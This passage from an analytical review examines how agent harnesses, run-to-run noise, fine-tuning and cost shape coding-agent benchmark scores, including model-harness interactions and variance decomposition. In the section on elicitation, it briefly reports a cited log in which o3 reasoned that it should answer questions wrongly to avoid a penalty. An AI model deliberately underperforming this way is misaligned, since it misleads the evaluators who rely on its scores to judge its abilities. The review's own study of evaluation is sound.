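These figures, in points, assume one run per harness and a flip rate of 13%. Averaging $k$ runs of each harness divides the figures by $\sqrt{k}$. The method predicts a spread of about 3.5 points for ten reruns of one configuration on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Liu and Han cite a study that measured spreads of 2.2 to 6.0 points in such reruns, so the prediction is about right.

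However, the flip rate depends on the tasks. In ShellBench, three attempts at the same task by the same agent gave mixed results 33% of the time. When three results are mixed, two of the three pairs disagree, so two runs would disagree on about 22% of tasks. That would make every figure in the table about 30% larger.

Chance could account for all the score differences in one of the best-known comparisons. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) ran two models in three harnesses, once each, on 50 command-line tasks. The spread between harnesses was 2 points with Qwen 3.6 Plus and 8 points with MiniMax M2.5. On a test of that size, three equally good harnesses would show a spread of about 6 points by chance. The 4.9-point spread on Agents' Last Exam also came mostly from single runs, so part of it is probably noise.

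A difference between harnesses can be statistically significant in one run but not over repeated runs. When Liu and Han tested three harnesses with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set of bugs, the scores in the first run were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a significant difference even after correction for multiple comparisons. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

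All of these calculations concern reruns on the same tasks. A claim that one harness will do better on new tasks is less certain, because different tasks might favor a different harness.

### What an average over models can hide

ShellBench's narrow range of 42.9% to 45.2% comes from averaging over 11 models. For a single model, the choice of harness often mattered much more. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed for the five highest-scoring models.

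| Model | OpenClaw | Pi | Hermes | Codex | Claude Code | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.4 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 55.4 | 9.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0 | 61.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 63.0 | 5.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.0 | 62.6 | 64.7 | 63.6 | 53.2 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60.0 | 54.6 | 61.1 | 63.7 | 54.1 | 9.6 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 48.7 | 56.0 | 44.6 | 49.4 | 38.1 | 17.9 |

Each score comes from 900 attempts, three at every task at each of three levels of reasoning effort. Scores typically varied by about 2 points between the first, second and third attempts, so the average of the three is accurate to a little over 1 point. Five equally good harnesses would show a spread of roughly 2.7 points by chance. Fable's spread is only modestly larger than chance could produce, but the other four spreads are far larger.

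Four of these five models did worst in Claude Code, while several weaker models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, did best there. These gains and losses largely cancel in the average, so a harness can lower one model's score by 8 points and still have an average almost as high as the other harnesses.

Koc and colleagues also break down the variation among the 55 scores. The models' averages account for 95.7% of it and the harnesses' averages for 0.36%. The remaining 4.0% comes from particular pairings of model and harness, and from noise. These shares depend heavily on which models are compared. The 11 models range from 19% to 62%, so differences between them were bound to account for most of the variation. Among the five best, the model's share falls to 65.6% and the harness's rises to 16.5%, leaving about 18% for pairings and noise. The harness therefore matters more to someone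 choosing between leading models than the first set of figures suggests.

ShellBench provides weaker evidence about which harness is best. Four of the five averages lie within 0.2 points of each other, and several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, which came first by 0.01 points. The ranking also depends on the marking rules. Many tasks require the agent to name the files it relied on. In the restaurant task, eight of GPT-6.1 Sol's nine attempts in Codex failed only because they didn't name all the required files, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw. When Koc and colleagues removed the criteria about sources and outdated information, Codex rose from fourth place to first.

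In an average, a harness's gains on some tasks can offset its losses on others, just as gains with some models can offset losses with others. Arjmandi compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's harnesses with deepagents, which works with models from any provider, on 80 tasks with two runs each. With Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's harness scored 1.25 points lower than deepagents (95% interval −10.0 to 7.5). With GPT-5.5, OpenAI's scored 1.25 points higher (−4.4 to 6.9). These intervals are too wide to show that the harnesses are equivalent.

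For Opus, the small average combines two large differences. Anthropic's harness was 9.0 points behind on the 61 tasks from software projects and 23.7 points ahead on the 19 programming-contest problems. Weighting the two results by the number of tasks gives exactly the overall figure:

$$\frac{61}{80}\times(-9.0) + \frac{19}{80}\times 23.7 \approx -1.25.$$

If the type of task made no difference, a contrast this large would be very unlikely (p = 0.003). But Arjmandi chose this way of dividing the tasks after seeing the results, and other divisions were possible, so the pattern needs confirmation on new tasks. GPT-5.5 showed no such contrast because it solved every contest problem in both harnesses. The choice of tasks may also have exaggerated the differences. Arjmandi deliberately included all 24 tasks on which the two companies' agents had disagreed in an earlier run, which raised their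 share from 9% of the original collection to 30% of the final test.

### Large gaps that survive

Chance can't explain the largest gaps. With 500 tasks and the same flip rate, the standard error of a difference is 1.6 points, so the 15-point gap that Epoch AI reported must come from the harnesses or how the evaluators set them up. For the revised version of Claw-SWE-Bench, Zheng and colleagues ran seven harnesses with three models on 350 bugs and repeated every combination three times. All seven harnesses had a full adapter, so unusable patches no longer distort the comparison.

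| Model | Best harness | Worst harness | Spread | Spread without GenericAgent and Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | Hermes Agent, 73.1% | GenericAgent, 62.9% | 10.2 | 4.4 |
| Qwen 3.6-flash | Hermes Agent, 62.8% | GenericAgent, 38.5% | 24.3 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Hermes Agent, 81.7% | GenericAgent, 71.5% | 10.2 | 5.6 |

Chance alone would produce a gap of about 2 points here, so all three gaps are real for these tasks. Much of each gap comes from GenericAgent, which was the worst harness with every model. Meta-Harness is an automatically improved version of GenericAgent, but Zheng and colleagues developed it on the same bugs they used for the test, so its scores aren't comparable with the rest. Among the other five harnesses, the gaps are roughly half as large. Removing the worst harness after seeing the results always shrinks a gap, but GenericAgent's consistent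 last place suggests a general weakness at bug fixing.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern. It tested seven harnesses with ten models on 274 general work tasks, such as cleaning sales data, and gave partial credit for each part of a task. For nine of the models, the gap between the best and worst harness was between 5.0 and 9.5 points. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, it was 39.2 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose.

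With seven harnesses and only one run of each, some of the 5-point spreads may be mostly noise, but Qwen's 39-point spread cannot be. Qwen did badly in Goose, yet Goose had the best score of all seven harnesses with GPT-5.6 Terra and with GLM-5.3-Flash, so it is not a poor harness in general. Qwen also did badly in Nanobot, scoring 34.3, but its scores in the other five harnesses were within 6.8 points of each other. The 39-point spread therefore comes from Qwen's low scores in two harnesses, and is a poor guide to what most users would gain or lose by switching.

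The gap between two harnesses can also depend on the measure. With GLM-5.3, OpenCode averaged 70.3 points and Codex 68.6, but OpenCode completed every part of the task without a safety violation 13.5 percentage points more often. A harness that leaves a small part of many tasks unfinished loses few points under partial credit but fails those tasks under all-or-nothing scoring, which SWE-bench and most of the other tests in this comparison use.

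Harness comparisons also depend on the baseline. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared a collection of harnesses, most of which their developers had designed for a particular benchmark, with the standard one from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They warn that many of their results are entirely relative to that baseline and would have been different with, for example, one that didn't allow tool calls. A large gain over a weak general harness may show only that the weak harness lacked something the task required, and doesn't imply that two well-developed harnesses would differ by as much.

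### When the ranking of models reverses

A harness can change the order of models on a leaderboard if it helps some models more than others. Raising every model's score by 10 points would leave the order the same. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether harnesses help some models more than others in *When Agents Fail*, using four general harnesses and four main models and running every task four times. The table shows two of the models' results on 45 SWE-bench bugs and on LOCA-Bench, a set of 75 tasks that require planning over long contexts.

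| Tasks | Harness | DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench bugs | Codex | 36.1% | 30.6% |
| SWE-bench bugs | OpenCode | 32.2% | 62.8% |
| LOCA-Bench | Codex | 50.7% | 87.0% |
| LOCA-Bench | OpenCode | 31.0% | 21.0% |

On the SWE-bench bugs, DeepSeek beats MiniMax by 6 points in Codex and loses by 31 in OpenCode. With four runs and a flip rate of 13%, the standard error of each gap would be about 2.7 points. The results probably vary more than that, since MiniMax in OpenCode fixed 82% of the bugs at least once in four tries but only 63% on average. DeepSeek's 6-point lead in Codex could therefore be luck, but luck is much less likely to explain the 36-point change in the gap between the two models.

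The reversal on LOCA-Bench is more secure because both leads are large, and it goes the opposite way, with MiniMax winning in Codex and DeepSeek winning in OpenCode. The better pairing of model and harness therefore depends on the task as well.

Some of the LOCA-Bench effect comes from the harness in general, since Codex had the best score there with all four main models, beating the next harness by 15 to 63 points. Long-context tasks probably depend more than bug-fixing tasks on how a harness handles old material, but Zhang and colleagues swapped whole harnesses, so they cannot isolate the cause. Many of the small effects in this debate come from bug-fixing tasks, for which even a bare command line gives the model most of what the task requires.

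Other gaps in the study come from attempts that never produced a proper result. On AgentSkillOS, a set of 30 tasks in which agents pick suitable skills and hand over finished files, MiniMax scored 93.5 in OpenCode and only 36.4 in Codex. Just over a third of the Codex attempts ended normally with output the grader could mark, and those averaged about 95. MiniMax seems to have been able to do much of the work in Codex but not to finish and deliver it reliably. The successful attempts may have been on easier tasks, however, so 95 probably overestimates what it could have scored on the whole set.

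Reversals also occur between the strongest models. In ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in Pi and lost to it by 7.6 in Claude Code. Both gaps are larger than reruns would normally produce. Someone who tested the models in only one of these harnesses would therefore have some statistical grounds for naming a winner, but which model won would depend on the harness.

### What a harness costs

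Two harnesses with the same score can differ greatly in cost. Liu and Han priced each run from its recorded tokens. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard bugs, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode. Each solved bug cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. The extra spending brought no detectable improvement.

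The number of tokens an attempt uses depends mainly on the instructions and tool definitions that the harness sends with every step, what it keeps in the history, and how many steps the model takes. The instructions and definitions take up 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three. It took 141 steps per bug, compared with Claude Code's 104, and its history grew at each step.

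Vats and Golev report a much larger difference. With both models, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. They say differences in how harnesses count tokens may contribute, but maintain that the ratio is robust because Goose does report a total.

That total looks too low. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, it works out to about 750 tokens per turn, even though Goose loads a list of the project's files at the start and its instructions include a guide to four skills. Even mini-SWE-agent, which has a single tool, starts with nearly 1,400 tokens in Liu and Han's tests. Goose's figure therefore probably leaves out most of the text it resends at each step. In Harness-Bench, which covers other tasks and models, OpenCode used only about 1.3 times as many tokens as Goose, and Goose cost slightly more per task. The true difference in Vats and Golev's test may be far less than 40 times.

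Smaller differences are common. *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, from the Belgian research institute imec, reports that the choice of harness and model could double the cost of a solved coding task, from $0.35 to $0.70. Popular harnesses differed less than expected in how many tasks they solved. In ShellBench, an average attempt cost an estimated $0.29 in Pi and $0.53 in OpenClaw. Pi was also the fastest, with a median of 1.3 minutes per attempt against 2.9 in OpenClaw.

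In Arjmandi's corrected figures, deepagents cost 1.2 times as much per solved task as OpenAI's harness with GPT-5.5, and 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as Anthropic's with Opus. The Opus figure is uncertain because 58 runs on the Anthropic account have no record of token use. The true ratio could be from 0.7 to 2.3, depending on which harness was responsible for the missing spending, so deepagents may have been cheaper.

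A cheap harness can be a reasonable choice even if it scores worse. GenericAgent, which came last on Claw-SWE-Bench, cost $86 to run on the 350 bugs with GLM 5.1, or about $0.39 per solved bug. OpenClaw cost $338, or about $1.36 per solved bug. Spending more doesn't reliably improve results. In Harness-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol cost almost three times as much in Nanobot as in OpenClaw and fully completed fewer tasks.

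A few attempts that use far more tokens than the rest can also largely determine the average. In Zhang and colleagues' study, when Qwen3.6-35B-A3B worked on SWE-bench bugs in the Pi harness, the 5% of attempts that used the most tokens accounted for about 83% of the total, and nearly all of the tokens went to attempts that failed.

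## Why a harness helps some models more than others

A model learns to act as an agent partly from records of agents at work, and each record comes from a particular harness. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on records of successful bug fixes from one harness. Each record contains what the harness sent at every step and how the model replied. Training makes similar replies more likely, so the model learns that harness's tool names, editing commands and usual order of work along with how to fix bugs. Another harness may require different commands. For example, the first might take the old text and its replacement, while the second needs a shell command that makes the change.

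### What fine-tuning in one harness does elsewhere

Most of the public records for training open-weight programming agents come from one harness, OpenHands. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) examined how well fine-tuned models work in other harnesses. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified bugs that each model fixed. SWE-Lego and Nebius were trained on OpenHands records, and SERA and Nex-N1 on other data.

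| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

Nebius scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. SWE-Lego scored 8.4% in OpenCode, mostly because OpenCode could not parse the format of the model's tool calls, so most attempts contained no usable action. This was the only case where a fine-tuned model did worse than its base model.

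Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the differences to fine-tuning, because the base models' scores vary by fewer points. But the base models also scored lower, so their scores had less room to fall. Qwen3-32B's score in mini-SWE-agent was only 28% of its score in OpenHands, compared with 31% to 71% for the three models built on it. *Harness Annealing* (2026), a paper on training models to rely less on a harness, points out that a model that does badly everywhere will vary little between harnesses.

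A better measure is how much fine-tuning raised the score in each harness. Nebius scored 24.5 points above its base model in OpenHands, 19.2 in Claude Code, 8.2 in OpenCode and 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent. Fine-tuning helped in all four, but a test in OpenHands would show almost four times the improvement that a mini-SWE-agent user would get. Differences in setup may account for some of the variation between harnesses, because the fine-tuned models' OpenHands scores were previously published, while the researchers measured those models' other scores themselves.

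In a cleaner test, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on 576 successful attempts that another model, GLM-4.7, had made in Claude Code, and compared Qwen's scores before and after.

| Harness | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42.8% | 52.8% | 10.0 points |
| OpenCode | 46.0% | 47.6% | 1.6 points |
| mini-SWE-agent | 35.4% | 39.2% | 3.8 points |

The difference between two of these gains is a model–harness interaction, the part of a score that belongs to a particular pairing. For Claude Code and OpenCode it is

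$$(52.8 - 42.8) - (47.6 - 46.0) = 8.4 \text{ points}.$$

Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that the model learned a planning skill that transfers between harnesses. Some of it may have transferred, but the gain in OpenCode is small enough to be chance, and most of the 10-point gain in Claude Code did not carry over. The fine-tuned model did slightly better in a newer release of Claude Code (54.6%), so it had not simply memorized the details of one version.

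They think that models learn different planning habits from different harnesses, such as when to stop exploring and start editing, and that a mismatch in these habits causes much of the loss. As evidence, they show that a plan from Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the original Qwen3-Coder-30B's score in Claude Code from 42.8% to 57.8%. However, Sonnet is a stronger model and could explore the project for up to 500 turns before handing over its plan. The 15-point gain therefore shows that a good plan helps, but it is weak evidence that Qwen had learned the wrong habits.

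Training in several harnesses seems to help. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small Qwen model was trained with reinforcement learning in many harness configurations. It did better than versions trained in any one of four configurations, including when tested in Claude Code. But varied training doesn't guarantee good results in other harnesses. Nex-N1 was trained on data in several formats and still did poorly in OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent.

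One risk of training a model and a harness together is that each may adapt to a version of the other that then changes. *JoMoHa* (2026) describes such a case on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. After several rounds of alternating training, removing the harness did not restore the model's earlier performance, apparently because the mismatch had changed how the model behaved even on its own.

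### Fitting the harness to the model

Developers also adapt harnesses to models, as OpenAI does with Codex's model-specific instructions. Independent evaluators sometimes have to do the same. According to its changelog, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* evaluation handles tools separately for OpenAI models released after GPT-5.1, with guards that stop Epoch's tools from overriding the ones native to Codex.

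If this fitting matters a lot, commercial models should do clearly better in their native harnesses, but the evidence is mixed. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in two other harnesses on 391 bugs, with 90% intervals from roughly 0 to 4 points. They also cite an advertised 2.4-point gain over Claude Code for the harness Zhipu built for its GLM model. Arjmandi and METR, as already described, found no clear advantage for native harnesses.

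In Runta's *FrontierHarness Eval*, the model Kimi K3 passed 56.7% of attempts in its native harness, Kimi Code, and 66.7% in a competitor's, Codex. But each of the 12 configurations had only 30 attempts, so the gap is three successes. With the 13% flip rate that Liu and Han measured on hard bugs, 12 equally good configurations would show a spread of about 15 points by chance, and the actual spread was 17 points.

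Vats and Golev found that each harness had typical failures that recurred with both models they tested. Failures in Goose usually involved reasoning, those in OpenHands-SDK involved verification or running out of turns, and OpenCode's agents tended to idle until time ran out. Fixing a weakness in the harness itself could raise every model's score, though not necessarily by the same amount.

### Harnesses improved by automated search

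People adapt a harness by reading failed attempts and changing the prompts or tools, and language models can now do much of this work. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0% without changing the model. Codex scored 71.9% in the paper's comparison.

The researchers began with a harness that had one tool, a command line. In each round, one agent attempted all 89 tasks at least twice, a second looked for the causes of failure, and a third edited the harness and predicted which tasks each edit would fix or break. The software compared the predictions with the next round's results and reversed edits that hadn't worked. After ten rounds, which took about 32 hours, they kept the harness with the highest score. It had a much larger command-line tool, a list of 12 lessons from earlier attempts, and a rule that made the agent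 run a check like the grader's before finishing.

The score of 77.0% doesn't show how well the harness handles new tasks, because the search and the test used the same 89 tasks. Choosing the best of ten rounds also tends to inflate the score through luck. With two attempts per task and a flip rate of 13%, the standard error of each round's score would be 1.9 points, and the best of ten equally good harnesses would score about 3 points above their average by chance. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole 7.3-point gain, but it could explain a good part.

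Lin and colleagues then tested the finished harness on different tasks and with different models. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 scored 75.6%, compared with 75.2% in the original harness. That is two more bugs out of 500, although the new harness used 12% fewer tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2, every other model or setting improved:

| Model | Original harness | After the search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
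| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.7% | 61.8% | 10.1 points |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 56.2% | 62.5% | 6.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36.5% | 41.6% | 5.1 points |
| GPT-5.4, medium or extra-high reasoning | – | – | 2.3 points each |

These results suggest that the search adapted the harness to Terminal-Bench more than to GPT-5.4. The gain carried over to other models attempting the same tasks but nearly vanished when GPT-5.4 attempted different ones. Bug-fixing tasks may also leave less for a harness to improve.

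The small gains at GPT-5.4's other reasoning settings are harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues point out that the search fitted the step and time limits to the high setting, and that extra-high reasoning pushed more attempts past the time limit. They also selected the harness for its score at the high setting, however, so luck may have inflated the 7.3-point gain there but not the 2.3-point gain.

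*HarnessCompass* (2026) ran a more demanding test by changing both the model and the tasks. A harness developed with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 68.0% to 76.0% on the tasks used to develop the harness, and from 70.2% to 73.6% on the remaining tasks. The gain on the new tasks was 3.4 points, less than half the 8-point gain on the development tasks.

Some search methods don't improve on a hand-written harness. *AutoSaddler* (2026) ran two earlier methods, GEPA and Meta-Harness, twice each and tested the four resulting harnesses on 112 new scenarios from GAIA2, a benchmark for general assistants. These harnesses averaged 47.9% to 51.5%, while the hand-written one averaged 51.5%. AutoSaddler's own method beat the two earlier methods by 7 to 8 points in a repeat search. This gain is more convincing than one on the tasks used in the search because it is on new tasks, but researchers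 who did not develop the method still need to confirm it.

### Do stronger models depend less on the harness?

A stronger model might adapt more easily to unfamiliar tools and need less guidance. Data from Ramp, a financial software company, provide some support for this. Ramp ran coding agents in their native harnesses and in a generic harness with only a command line. The blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) compares the results with each model's score on a general intelligence index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The table shows the three largest losses and the three best results in the generic harness.

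| Model | Intelligence index | Native harness | Generic harness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 points |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 points |

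Among all 13 models, those with a higher index tended to lose less in the generic harness. The trend falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051), and the index accounts for about 30% of the variation in the changes.

micjm's post doesn't give the number of tasks. All 12 scores in the table are multiples of 0.2 points, however, which would fit 500 attempts per score. If so, and if about 13% of outcomes flip between runs, the standard error of each change is about 1.6 points. Chance could then hardly explain losses of 9 or 10 points, but Opus's gain would be borderline.

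The developer may matter as much as the model's ability. Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index score, yet Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8. The two models with the largest losses are from OpenAI, and the two with the best results are from Anthropic. Anthropic's models might have been trained more on a plain command line, or OpenAI's native harness might help its models more. Thirteen models are too few to separate these explanations from a general effect of capability.

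Other evidence from programming tasks agrees with Ramp's. Liu and Han found that removing Claude Code's file-editing tools, removing its command line, or using a year-old release each changed Claude Opus 5's result by at most one bug out of 45 hard ones. In Lin and colleagues' study, the three weaker models gained more from the improved harness than GPT-5.4 did at its other settings, though the weakest, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, gained less than DeepSeek.

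Strong models can still be sensitive to the harness on general tasks, as GPT-6 Astra was in ShellBench. Starace's prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive also failed on GAIA, although one of the harnesses there had different tools.

Zhang and colleagues, in their position paper on disclosing harnesses, argue that better models will not remove these effects, because a stronger model may make fewer errors but still depends on the harness to report them. They say that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code, instead of removing them, as its models improved. They also cite "double-digit pass-rate gains" on frontier models from Lin and colleagues' search. The original results are less favorable to their case, since GPT-5.4 gained at most 7.3 points and only DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a double-digit gain.

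Most established harnesses deliver error messages, so the argument about error reports doesn't imply that switching between them will change a strong model's performance much. The available results suggest that some leading models, especially Anthropic's, need little more than a command line to fix bugs. These results don't show that being more capable makes a model less sensitive to the harness on other kinds of work.

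### Shared harnesses and native harnesses

Giving every model the same harness doesn't necessarily put them on equal terms. In Ramp's data, GPT-6.1 Terra beats Claude Opus 5.5 by 2.6 points when each runs in its native harness but loses by 10.6 when both have only a command line. The command line suits Opus far better than Terra, even though neither developer's product is involved. Among the four fine-tuned models that Thangarajah and colleagues tested, SERA came first in OpenHands, Nex-N1 in Claude Code and SWE-Lego in mini-SWE-agent.

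A native harness lets a model work as its developer intended, but the score then also reflects the developer's work on the harness. Zhang and colleagues cite a comparison on SWE-bench Pro in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in the standard harness, so comparing Opus's native score with the other models' standard scores would make its lead look much larger. The native score may still be more useful to someone choosing a product, since customers get the model and the harness together.

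One compromise is to keep most of the harness the same but adapt the tools to each model. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the same tasks, prompts and budgets, but let each use its provider's native tool interface. The paper contrasts this with DeepSWE, a benchmark that gives every model a single command-line tool. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored within a point of each other on DeepSWE but more than 30 points apart on ExpertCrowd-SWE. This comparison doesn't show that the tools caused the difference, because ExpertCrowd-SWE also gives partial credit and uses different tasks, which its designers selected to be hard for current models.

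*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) suggests that an outside evaluator can come close to developers' results with a simple ReAct loop, tools suited to each family of models, and no tuning for particular tasks. In 61 of 66 comparisons on four programming benchmarks, this harness matched or exceeded the developer's published score within the confidence interval. Wide intervals make a match easier, so some models could still score a few points higher in their developers' own harnesses.

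## Comparisons that separate the model from the harness

The choice between testing models in a shared harness and in their native ones depends on whether the score is meant to show the most a model can do, how models compare under the same conditions, or how well a finished product works.

### Three claims that a score can support

A model's best performance in any harness matters most when the ability is dangerous, such as breaking into computer systems, because an attacker can choose any harness and keep improving it. Evaluators of such abilities work on elicitation, getting the best performance they can out of a model. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up Codex for outside assessors, access to the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version of the model. One genuine success in any harness shows that the model can do the task, but failures in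 many harnesses don't prove that it can't, because it might succeed in one that hasn't been tried. The model may also hold back. Kirgis and colleagues cite a log in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because doing too well would bring a penalty.

Researchers usually compare two models by running both in the same harness. If model A beats model B, the result shows that A is better in that harness. A may also be better in others, but showing this takes more evidence.

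Someone choosing a coding tool needs to know how the product performs as shipped, with its own harness, default limits and price. It doesn't matter to them whether that performance comes from the model or the harness. How success is judged matters more, since Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that project maintainers would reject about half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the tests.

Whether a limit on an agent is a flaw in the test depends on what the score is claimed to measure. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a token budget that stops an agent early. If the test is meant to measure a general capacity for cyberattacks, the score is too low. If it is meant to measure one model in one harness with that budget, the score is accurate but may not apply to other setups.

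### Two models in two harnesses

In a hypothetical example, two models each run in two harnesses.

| | Harness X | Harness Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| Model B | 52 | 58 | 55 |
| Average | 56 | 54 | 55 |

Model A leads by 8 points in harness X, model B leads by 8 in harness Y, and their averages tie. An evaluator worried about dangerous abilities would compare the models in their best harnesses, where A leads 60 to 58. A researcher with one fixed harness would report an 8-point lead for whichever model that harness suits. If both developers shipped their models in harness Y, a customer would be right to choose B.

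In MedicalHarness, Wang and colleagues use a standard formula to split such scores into parts. The score of model $m$ in harness $h$ on run $r$ is

$$y_{mhr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mhr},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is how far the model's average lies from it, and $\beta_h$ is the same for the harness. The interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ is whatever the pairing adds beyond those two, and $\varepsilon_{mhr}$ is the difference between one run and the pairing's average.

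Here $\mu$ is 55. Both model effects are zero, and the harness effects are +1 for X and −1 for Y. Without an interaction, both models would score 56 in X and 54 in Y. A actually scores 4 points more than that in X and 4 less in Y, and B does the opposite. To get shares of the variation, we square each score's distance from 55 and add them up, then do the same for each part:

$$\underbrace{68}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{0}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{4}_{\text{harness}} + \underbrace{64}_{\text{interaction}}.$$

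The interaction accounts for 94% of the variation, the harness for 6% and the model for none.

With only one run per pairing, the interaction also includes any noise. If the test had 100 tasks and the 13% flip rate that Liu and Han measured, the standard error of each lead would be 3.6 points. The 8-point leads would then be fairly good evidence, but the 2-point lead between the best pairings could easily be luck. Choosing each model's best harness from the same scores also tends to inflate both models' best scores.

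### How large the parts are in practice

The MedicalHarness results come from 8,025 attempts. Averaged over four kinds of medical task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12% and differences between runs for 18%. When agents had to find facts in long patient histories, the harness alone accounted for 25% and the interaction for 15%. On clinical data workflows, where agents rarely succeeded, differences between runs accounted for 40%, slightly more than the model's 36%.

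In their position paper on disclosing harnesses, Zhang and colleagues report a very different balance. They ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 SWE-bench bugs in three harness configurations, with two runs each. The minimal configuration had no retries or context compression, while the fullest checked the agent's work at each step and could roll back to an earlier state. Moving from the minimal to the fullest raised GLM's score by 13 points and the other two models' scores by 8.5 points each. Applying the same formula to their nine average scores gives the last row of this table.

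| Comparison | Model | Harness | Interaction | Reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical example | 0% | 6% | 94% | – |
| MedicalHarness | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |
| ShellBench | 96% | 0.4% | 4%, including noise | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3% | 88% | 9%, including noise | – |

The last two rows differ mostly because the researchers chose to compare different things. ShellBench covered weak and strong models in five established harnesses. Zhang and colleagues picked three models that a leaderboard placed close together, then deliberately made the harnesses unequal. They don't claim that their ratio is universal, but they do argue that on long tasks, harnesses often matter at least as much as the choice among leading models. Their grid shows that this can happen, but not how often.

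Zhang and colleagues also count six ranking reversals in nine comparisons as evidence of an interaction, but this evidence is weaker than it sounds. Six is the maximum for three models in three harnesses, and if the models were equally good and chance decided their order in each harness, all six would occur 47% of the time. Only one lead in the grid exceeds 3 points.

In the MedicalHarness study, the harness mostly affected whether the agent delivered an answer, and had much less effect on whether the answer was right. On clinical calculations and patient histories, the share of attempts that ended with an answer differed between harnesses by up to 54 points for the same model. On the questions that all five harnesses answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. Those questions may have been easier than the rest, which would shrink the differences somewhat.

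To test mechanisms individually, Wang and colleagues built a harness in which context summaries, a planning tool and direct access to the task's tools could each be turned on or off. They limited the input to about 65,000 tokens so that the summaries would be used. On browser tasks, removing the summaries lowered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score by 39 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 17. Removing the planning tool lowered GPT-OSS's score by 18 points and made no clear difference to Qwen's, so the same mechanism can help one model and not another.

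Scores also depend on the choice of tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyzes a leaderboard and finds that how well a model or harness suits a particular task accounts for more variation than its general quality. It recommends choosing a model and harness separately for each task. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimates how consistent a model's position on safety tests would be across harnesses and benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate is 0.25, but with only five models the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.88. The largest source of variation was that different models did well on different benchmarks.

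### What evaluators should hold fixed

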